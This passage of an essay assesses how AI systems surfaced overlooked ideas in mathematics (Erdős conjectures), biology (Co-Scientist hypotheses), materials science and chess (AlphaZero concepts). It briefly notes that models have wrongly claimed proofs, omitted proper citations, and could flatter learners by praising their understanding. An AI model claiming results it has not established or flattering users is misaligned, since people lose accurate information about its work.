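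Markov chains are a standard tool, but Alexeev and colleagues write that this use of them seems to have been overlooked since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They then proved several related conjectures with this approach, again with help from models.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a much better-known conjecture. The company had tested this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, including one from 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart.

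A row of n points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. A circle of radius 5 around a grid point passes through 12 others, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). If the grid shrinks by a factor of 5, those 12 points are at distance 1, and there are about 6n pairs.

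Finding distances that recur even more often is a matter of factorising numbers. Write the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form with whole a and b are called Gaussian integers. The squared distance from the origin, a² + b², equals (a + bi)(a − bi), so some ordinary primes split into two factors:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor from each line gives a point at a squared distance of 5 × 13 = 65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. The points (4, 7) and (8, −1) are equally far from the origin, since 16 + 49 and 64 + 1 are both 65.

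Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of choices, but it also enlarges the circle, so the grid needs more points. The primes that split also get larger, and the gain shrinks. The number of pairs in Erdős's construction grows faster than any multiple of n but more slowly than n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could reach such a power, and most mathematicians believed him.

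OpenAI's model applied the same idea to different numbers. A *number field* extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of a polynomial, such as i or √2. Its *degree* is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi and can be arbitrarily high. In a suitable field of high degree, one small prime splits into many pairs of factors, which allows many choices in a construction without moving on to larger primes. The numbers in these fields are still complex numbers, so each one marks a point in the plane.

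Each time the degree rises a step, the number of points grows by a roughly constant factor, and so does the number of neighbours (points at distance 1) that a typical point has. Suppose, for illustration, that these factors were 1,000 and 2. A set of n points would then have about n^0.1 neighbours per point and about n^1.1 pairs at distance 1, and the exponent would stay near 1.1 as n grew.

The argument also needs infinitely many such fields in which other quantities do not grow fast enough to cancel the gain. Number theorists had known how to build these since the 1960s, from work by Golod and Shafarevich. The disproof joined two bodies of published work whose readers rarely overlapped, as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis did, though Swanson's hypothesis came without a proof.

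### Why nobody had tried it

OpenAI asked nine mathematicians to examine the result. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter proof and their separate reflections on it. Bloom thinks people missed the construction because four unlikely things had to be true of one good mathematician: they had to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove it despite Erdős's belief, expect other number fields to be worth exploring at length, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that the necessary fields existed.

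His co-authors' experiences support his view. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who know the number theory, had never heard of it. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little but never thought of trying to disprove it.

Jacob Tsimerman did try, and considered number fields, but only those of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, which he describes as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Will Sawin explains that experiments with a single field would have discouraged anyone, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field of the right kind gives Erdős's old bound again. A field of degree 100 does no better than one of degree 2, so such experiments give no reason to let the degree grow.

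Shankar notes that a significant majority of the model's chain of thought, the working it wrote before answering, consists instead of attempts to build a counterexample. At one point the model wrote that the enormous degree of some number fields might be a source of counterexamples, and continued, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

Wood's remarks bear on informational uplift. She believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much effort as they spent reading the model's. The best ordinary alternative, assembling those experts, was therefore good enough to solve the problem, but nobody had a reason to do it, and without the model it probably would not have happened. She adds that one success does not show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model's paper did not properly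 cite the closely related ideas it built on.

### What mathematicians did with the connection

Mathematicians quickly began improving the model's construction, which split several ordinary primes. After reading it, Sawin saw that splitting one was enough. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues exceeds n by a factor of n raised to a power of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In a separate refinement, Sawin increased that exponent to 0.014.

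Four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, then applied the idea to another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture. Adding every pair from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, including each number with itself, gives seven different sums, and multiplying the same pairs gives nine different products. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 give only seven products but ten sums, the most that four numbers can produce. The conjecture stated that for any large set, at least one of the two counts must come close to the square of the set's size.

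Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved the conjecture for real numbers, again using number fields of growing degree. They multiply a set with few sums by a set with few products. By their rough estimate, the larger of the resulting set's two counts, sums or products, is the set's size raised to a power only about 0.00000087 below 2. The conjecture for whole numbers, which interested Erdős most, remains open.

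Bloom and colleagues say the unit distance counterexample inspired them to return to the problem. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated one. Otherwise the main ideas were their own. They took from the earlier disproof the view that fields of growing degree are a good place to look for counterexamples.

*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to look for. Huang used a version of the model released before either disproof was public and turned off web search. He told the model that counterexamples to the conjecture exist and that mathematicians had recently proved this, but he did not mention number fields. Seven of eight runs produced a correct proof, and the other produced an incomplete argument with the gap identified.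 All seven proofs use number fields of growing degree, and two construct their sets differently from any public proof.

A publicly available model could therefore have disproved the conjecture before people did, if someone had asked it for a disproof. Huang suggests that a user who did not know the answer could run one attempt at a proof and another at a disproof, using about twice as much computation. That is probably too optimistic, because his prompt also assured the model that a proof existed, and Barreto and Price's experience suggests that such assurance matters. A user could give the same assurance in both attempts, but in one of them the model would be trying to prove something false, and somebody would have to work out which.

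Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, later proved that this kind of construction cannot produce a counterexample in any one fixed field, which confirmed that the growing degree is essential. Someone who had tried the method one field at a time would have seen the same discouraging pattern that Sawin describes for unit distances.

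AI systems went from finding published solutions in October 2025 to disproving a major conjecture in May 2026, but they still fail on most of the hard problems in Bloom's list when the budget is small. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems $300 per problem to resolve 68 interesting and difficult problems that were open in August 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

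## Hypotheses offered to biologists and materials scientists

Mathematicians can check a suggested connection by reading a proof, but biologists usually have to run an experiment, which may take months or years. In 2024, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, avoided the wait by giving an AI system a question that his laboratory had already answered in unpublished work, so he could compare its suggestions with the known result immediately.

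### How a piece of DNA crosses between species

The question concerned bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to the target cell. A phage normally has a narrow range of hosts because most tails can attach to only one species of bacterium, or only some strains of it.

Penadés studies phage satellites, stretches of DNA that lie dormant in a bacterium until a phage becomes active there. The satellite then copies itself and uses parts of the phage to travel to other cells. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) described an unusual family of satellites, called cf-PICIs, that make their own capsids. Under the electron microscope, Penadés's team saw capsids about 46 nanometres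 across attached to phage tails, alongside the phage's own capsids of about 60 nanometres. The satellite had no genes for making tails. When the researchers disabled its capsid and packaging genes one at a time, it stopped or almost stopped spreading.

Researchers still could not explain why identical cf-PICIs occur in different species of bacteria, when the tails they borrow should confine them to one. Penadés and the structural biologist Tiago Costa found the answer in their laboratories at Imperial (He, Patkowski et al., 2025). When the host cell bursts, the satellite's capsids come out without tails. They then attach to loose tails from other phages, including phages of unrelated species, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The researchers call this "tail piracy".

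In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés blames his own assumptions for the time this took. He had always believed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete, infective particle. In one strain of *Klebsiella*, the satellite copied itself and filled its capsids but never reached other cells. He suspected the receiving bacteria were the problem, so he tried many different ones.

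The explanation came from a student who was deleting six dormant phages from an *E. coli* strain, one at a time. Removing one of them stopped the transfer, although the satellite still became active. Penadés realised that one phage might be activating the satellite while another supplied the tails. Microbiologists had known for half a century that capsids from one mutant phage and tails from another join in a test tube, but he says nobody had thought of combining parts from different phages.

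### The question and the five answers

The system was Google's Co-Scientist. Its developers describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, Nature, 2026) as a set of "agents", each using the company's Gemini language model for a different task. One proposes hypotheses, and another searches the literature and criticises the hypotheses. A third compares them through simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Another rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

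Costa had tried the system first, asking how bacteria start *conjugation*, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another. He says biologists have failed to explain this for 70 years. The system returned five hypotheses that impressed him, but testing even the first would have taken months. Penadés, who was at the meeting, proposed using the satellite question instead.

The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question, a short background and published work, including the 2023 paper. They did not give it their unpublished data, which they had kept secret while applying for a patent. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so startled by the first one that he emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer, which it did not.

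The top hypothesis was that cf-PICI capsids interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. Another was that the satellites might also spread by conjugation. A third was that the capsid might carry proteins that attach to a bacterium without any tail, but the laboratory's experiments showed that the tail is essential. Penadés says some of the suggestions would have applied to any phage satellite, so they could not explain what was special about this family. He considered all five easy to test.

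Gottweis and colleagues write that the top hypothesis "precisely matched" the laboratory's main discovery. Penadés says the system had the final picture right but did not explain how or when capsids and tails from different phages would meet. It did not propose that capsids leave the cell without tails, which was the idea his laboratory had been missing. He says "the reply was crap" when the researchers objected that the hypothesis made no sense without such a mechanism.

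It did recommend studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that the laboratory already knew determine which tails a capsid can bind. It also listed about 15 papers as relevant to the top hypothesis, and Penadés says they were real and made sense.

### How much was already in the 2023 paper

One objection is that the researchers had supplied most of the answer. The title of the 2023 paper already states that these satellites steal tails. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, concludes that the system "was fed everything it needed to find the answer". Penadés agrees that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and says the system put the bits together.

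The necessary inference is short:

1. cf-PICIs make their own capsids but take their tails from phages.
2. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter.
3. The same cf-PICIs occur in many species of bacteria.
4. They therefore probably use tails from many different phages.

The first statement is in the 2023 paper, the second is textbook knowledge, and the third was part of the question. In the terms of Swanson's fish-oil work, Co-Scientist surfaced a connection between published facts, and the hypothesis followed from it. Penadés calls this "connecting the dots" and does not think the system produced anything completely novel.

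The inference is short, but Penadés and his colleagues knew all three facts for years without making it. The blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, which summarises the published test, adds that the researchers gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and none suggested the interaction between capsids and tails. According to Kowatek, some failed even when they had the paper containing the answer. Those systems are now old, and most had only minutes to work, while Co-Scientist had days. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about current models, though it does show that the background material did not give the answer away.

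The popular comparison of ten years with two days is misleading. Penadés was almost ready to publish on these satellites in 2010, and much of the following decade went into establishing what they were. Co-Scientist received the results of that work as background, so it did not have to solve the part of the problem that required a laboratory.

Costa guesses that if the hypothesis had arrived earlier, half of his team's experiments might have failed instead of 90 percent, which would have saved six months to a year. Google DeepMind puts the saving at "years". Neither figure comes from a comparison, and when the interviewers asked Costa which experiments he would have skipped, he found it very difficult to say.

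Penadés thinks Co-Scientist succeeded because it lacked his bias about complete particles, but a second test of his suggests a less flattering explanation. His laboratory had another unpublished result, an explanation for why plasmids, small rings of DNA that move between bacteria, lack the short sequences that would let phages carry them and spread them far more widely. The explanation was that plasmids are less selfish than biologists had assumed, and that too much movement would harm them. Most of Co-Scientist's hypotheses treated plasmids as selfish, as most of the literature does, and Penadés found them "pretty cool, but they were wrong".

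The system is biased in that it tends to inherit the framing of the papers it reads, although in the satellite case it happened not to apply an assumption that had misled the specialists. A user who doesn't already know the answer cannot easily tell whether the system has inherited a misleading assumption or avoided one.

### The suggestion his team had never considered

Penadés already knew about tail piracy, so the match tested the system but did not teach him anything. The suggestion about conjugation, however, was new to him. Biologists think of satellites as travelling with phages and plasmids as travelling by conjugation, and neither Penadés nor Costa, an expert on conjugation, had ever questioned that division for cf-PICIs. They emailed Eduardo Rocha at the Pasteur Institute, who studies both satellites and conjugation, and he replied that he had never considered the idea either.

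This case offers better evidence of unfamiliarity than most. Three specialists, one of them outside the project, all said the idea was new to them, though they were among the people most likely to have thought of it. The idea is also plausible, since DNA needs only a short sequence to become transferable by conjugation, and conjugation is less restricted to particular hosts than phages are.

Experiments support the hypothesis that Penadés already knew, but the one his team had never thought of remains open. The laboratories had begun testing it by the time of the 2025 interview. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of the five hypotheses had opened new avenues of research. At a symposium in 2026, Penadés said of the hypothesis new to his team, "we are now working on that". No result seems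 to have appeared since.

### Liver drugs, with a comparison

Gary Peltz, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, works on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. He tested suggestions from Co-Scientist against his own. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Peltz asked the system for testable hypotheses about *epigenomic* changes in fibrosis, chemical changes that affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. It proposed three kinds of protein as drug targets. Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two others. Peltz picked EZH2 because drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The other was SMARCA2/4, part of a protein complex that interacts with genetic switches active in scarred livers.

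The team tested all five targets in organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, carried a fluorescent label. The researchers added TGFβ, a protein that causes scarring, and a drug that blocks one of the targets. They measured how much the organoids glowed and counted cells to see whether the drug was toxic.

| Target | Who proposed it | Drugs tested | Result in the organoids |
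|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three different drugs | All three blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One | Did not reduce fibrosis, and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One | Did not reduce fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One | Did not reduce fibrosis |

Vorinostat attracted the most interest because US regulators have already approved it to treat cancer. TGFβ changed how accessible the DNA was around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91 percent. The organoids it protected also contained more of the liver's working cells.

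This study comes closer to measuring informational uplift than the mathematical cases did, because it compares the system with an ordinary alternative, an experienced researcher with access to the literature. Two of the system's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's did. But five targets are too few to rule out chance. If two of the five were going to work whoever proposed them, both would be among the system's three 30% of the time. There was also only one expert, who may have been unlucky. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Google's parent company, though the failure of the DNMT1 drug is reported as plainly as the successes.

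The test also measured prevention rather than cure, because the organoids received the drugs together with the protein that causes scarring. Patients usually have scars already. In *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025), Peltz says his laboratory is now testing whether vorinostat reduces established fibrosis. The organoids also lack immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases.

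The suggestion to treat liver fibrosis with vorinostat was new to Peltz, but a few earlier researchers had already tried it. It surprised him even though he was writing a grant application on the subject at the time. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered the drug for this purpose, but their next sentence cites earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz told Dolan that he had searched a medical database and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and only two had tested it against the disease.

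According to Dolan, Peltz picked his targets because they had more published support than the AI's. A researcher will rarely prioritize a drug with two relevant papers among 180,000, but a system that can read widely may find it. There is probably a good reason most ideas with so little support have not attracted more, so the approach depends on being able to test the suggestions cheaply.

### Leukaemia drugs and the 2026 account

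Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five for laboratory tests. Three inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with heavily treated patients, and the system proposed trying it earlier in the disease.

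The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. Its results varied widely between cell lines. The measure is the concentration that halves the cells' viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

- 10 nanomolar in KG-1a leukaemia cells
- 144 in NOMO-1 leukaemia cells
- 180 in the comparison cells, which were not leukaemic
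- 870 in HL-60 leukaemia cells
- 1,750 in MOLM-13 leukaemia cells

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells, but their figures also show that two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to the drug than the comparison cells. If patients' cells behave like these, KIRA6 would harm other cells before it worked against those forms of the disease. The idea was also only partly new, because other researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own review noted this and rated the hypothesis moderately novel.

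Four of these eight drugs had a clear effect, but experts had already removed most of the system's suggestions, so this is not its success rate. Gottweis and colleagues also do not report a comparison set of drugs that the same experts chose without the system, so Peltz's small comparison is more informative.

The Nature paper also includes expert ratings, which were much less impressive than the laboratory results. Biomedical researchers ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5. The researchers rated Co-Scientist's answers 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues call this evaluation too small for reliable conclusions.

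They also point out that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls, and that failed experiments are seldom published. Both gaps can make old or refuted ideas look new. The developers expect newer models, such as Gemini 3, to produce better hypotheses, but a better model would still lack the results of unpublished experiments.

### A mechanism in T cells

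Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, describes a case that needed no specialized system. His account is in Bubeck and colleagues' collection, as are those of the ratio cover and the clique-avoiding codes. He showed GPT-5 Pro his laboratory's unpublished results on T cells, a type of immune cell, exposed to 2-deoxyglucose. This compound resembles glucose and interferes with how cells use it, so the natural explanation for its effects is a shortage of energy.

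The model suggested that the compound was instead disrupting *glycosylation*, in which cells attach chains of sugar to their proteins. Unutmaz's team had not thought of this. The suggestion is useful because an experiment could distinguish it from the energy explanation. The compound also resembles mannose, a sugar cells need to build those chains, so extra mannose should reverse the effect if glycosylation is the cause but do little if the cells are short of energy.

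Unutmaz adds a caveat about an earlier preprint, so his case cannot show that the model reached the mechanism without help from published work. This matters more for who deserves credit than for whether his team learned something, since they had not made the connection themselves.

### Unexplored pairs of concepts in materials science

All these suggestions went to people who could test them. Google DeepMind argues in *Conjecture Machines* that such testing is becoming the bottleneck in science, because AI systems make hypotheses easy to produce while cells still need time to grow. One response is to ask experts which suggestions look worth pursuing.

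In a study published in 2026, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used a language model to extract the main concepts from the abstracts of materials science papers, and linked two concepts whenever they appeared in the same abstract. In the resulting large network, a missing link marks a pair that researchers have apparently not studied together. The team trained a second model on older versions of the network to predict which missing links would appear later. They then showed materials scientists unexplored pairs related to their own work and interviewed them about the pairs. The scientists found some of them interesting and new.

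The second model learns to predict which concepts scientists will combine, and scientists also combine concepts because of fashion or funding. A correct prediction therefore shows that somebody will write the paper, but it doesn't show that the material will work. The vocabulary problem can also make a missing link misleading, since one group may have studied the pair for years under other names.

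An expert's interest in a suggestion is useful evidence that it is not absurd and that the expert had not already dismissed it. It is much weaker evidence that the suggestion is right, because an untested idea can still interest an expert by being surprising or having a plausible explanation of why it might work. The same limit applies to trials in which reviewers rate research ideas from AI systems and from people.

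In the biology cases, experts were often interested in hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. Peltz had published evidence for both of his targets, and both failed. Oncologists picked the eight leukaemia drugs as the most promising on a longer list, but four had little effect. Penadés admired the hypotheses about plasmids and knew they were wrong only because his laboratory had already found a different answer.

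## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from a chess program, tested whether four grandmasters could already apply them, let the players study examples, and tested them again. Nobody had done a similar first test with the biologists, although they could say that a suggestion was new to them.

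The program, AlphaZero, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. This is not surfacing in the usual sense, because AlphaZero cannot explain its moves or offer ideas. The researchers had to extract the concepts from its neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human concepts there, and Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack.

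### How to find a concept nobody has named

Given a chess position, AlphaZero's network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore continuations, and ends with one line of play rated best and many rated worse.

As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers used, produces 16,384 of them. The researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

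They find v without knowing in advance what the concept is:

1. They pick a position where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. Whatever separates the versions is probably something the program learned late in training.
2. They record the line that the search rates best and one that it rates clearly worse. If the two are nearly equal, they skip the pair, because the choice between them was arbitrary.
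3. They require the better line to score at least as high at every step t. In symbols, v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. If the plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality.
4. They add the same requirement for worse lines that branch off a move or more later.
5. From all the lists v that meet every requirement, they take the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs.

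The last step is a convex optimization problem. The permitted lists form a convex set, so a computer can find the smallest one without getting stuck on a list that is only better than its neighbours. Keeping the total small also pushes most weights to zero. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 7 on the better line and 3, 2 and 8 on the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the lines by 2, and so do (1, 1, 0). But the second activation is the same on both lines, so giving it any weight is a waste, and minimizing the total removes it. (The calculation also needs a rule against using only zeros, which would satisfy the inequality without separating anything.)

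This method can only find concepts that correspond to a straight direction in the network. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss others.

### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the resulting lists represented ideas that every strong player knows, or applied to just one position, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

The first filter, *teachability*, tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions in which the best line satisfied the same inequalities. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much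 less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter was *novelty* compared with human games. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and measured how accurately they could reconstruct v from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games reconstructed v better for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

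The novelty filter is based on how AlphaZero's network represents the games grandmasters have played, not on what grandmasters know. An idea that players understand but rarely get to use could therefore pass. The first round of puzzles is better evidence that a concept was unfamiliar to a particular player.

### The grandmasters' scores

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each round.

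The players first solved puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the tests before and after the study phase. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for studying. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

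| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16. It also reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice. Three players saw 24 different positions and the fourth saw 31.

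Few of the stories in mathematics and biology include a table like this one. Its first column records what each player could do beforehand, so nobody has to rely on memory. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but their opinions could not affect their scores because AlphaZero's line fixed the right answer in advance. However, "correct" here means agreeing with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where the program is much stronger than any person, but few other subjects have a comparable standard.

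### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to attack it, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn is on h6, on the side where Black is about to castle.

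The pawn's move to h6 matters four moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players are taught to avoid such trades because a queen is usually counted as 9 points and a knight and bishop together as 6. White stands better here because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they think using it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly may be new. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four.

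The Lichess blogger doubts that the players lacked the concept. He argues that people often see an idea but reject it because they overlook a critical move later in the line. A player could easily consider moving the bishop to g5 and dismiss it without seeing the sacrifice. The low first scores might therefore reflect weaker calculation rather than missing knowledge.

This could explain the first scores, but it explains the improvement less well, because an hour of study is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much better. Studying could, however, teach the player which lines are worth calculating, which is much of the practical use of a chess concept.

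### What else could have raised the scores

The biggest weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters, although it used random positions as a control for the student network. Nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have gained from studying a dozen random AlphaZero solutions, or from getting used to the puzzles.

The grandmasters may also have learned that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious moves. Their argument is only partly reassuring, since one of the grandmasters solved none of the first 12 puzzles and may have learned a lot just from seeing what kind of answer AlphaZero gives. The strict marking addresses the concern better, because a surprising move received no credit without the right reasoning.

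The researchers could have checked this with fairly little extra work by using a swap control. Each player studied different concepts, so the final test could have included a few puzzles from another player's set. If a player improved just as much on concepts they had never studied, the gain would come from practice or a general habit of looking for strange moves.

Chance could also explain the gains. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten changes were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. The size of the gains is somewhat stronger evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and for the reported counts the usual formula gives a standard error of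 at least about 0.3. At 0.3, the average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although the results came from only four people.

The paper presents its result as a proof of concept and recommends a larger study. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) is less cautious, citing the paper as showing that interpreting AlphaZero "surfaces novel chess concepts that can teach human grandmasters". The scores make that likely, but they could also have risen because the grandmasters got better at this kind of puzzle. The scores also don't measure informational uplift, which would require comparing the method with a good coach or an ordinary chess engine.

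### A concept or a set of patterns

The players never saw a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues later described the one behind the bishop move as using tactical ideas that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, a description that would fit much strong chess. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king, and the researchers concede that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

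The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering particular positions, but they may have learned to recognise similar arrangements of pieces without grasping any general idea. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tests this distinction in a chess network with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so removes many familiar arrangements. On Chess960 positions, detectors trained on ordinary chess lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy on five human concepts, such as control of the centre. The paper concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns, although the detectors kept most of their accuracy. Giving the grandmasters Chess960 puzzles on the concepts they were taught would have been a similar test.

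### A later experiment with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the comparison that the chess study lacks. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a program that practised on 1,000 networks found the strategy within five minutes.

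The researchers randomly assigned participants to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. Each later generation watched recorded moves from the previous generation, without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and it survived to the last generation in nine of them. Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in each later generation also described the strategy in writing, though they had only watched moves and nobody would pass their descriptions on. So people can turn a machine's examples into a concept they can state. But the researchers had designed the task so that the strategy would be hard to find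 and easy to learn, and AlphaZero's concepts are much harder to put into words.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professionals' ordinary games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. This dependence peaked in the years after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a top professional, and its rise brought human play closer to that of the engines. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and there was no comparison group of professionals who avoided AI. The title's claim that AI taught the players is plausible, but these games alone are not enough to establish it.

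### Extending the method

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Other researchers can inspect Leela, whereas AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should teach their concepts to people directly, in conversation. That would be surfacing in the full sense, and learners could ask questions, which the grandmasters could not. It would also bring back the risk of a flattering match, since a model can praise a learner's understanding, whereas answers to a chess puzzle are checked against the right one.

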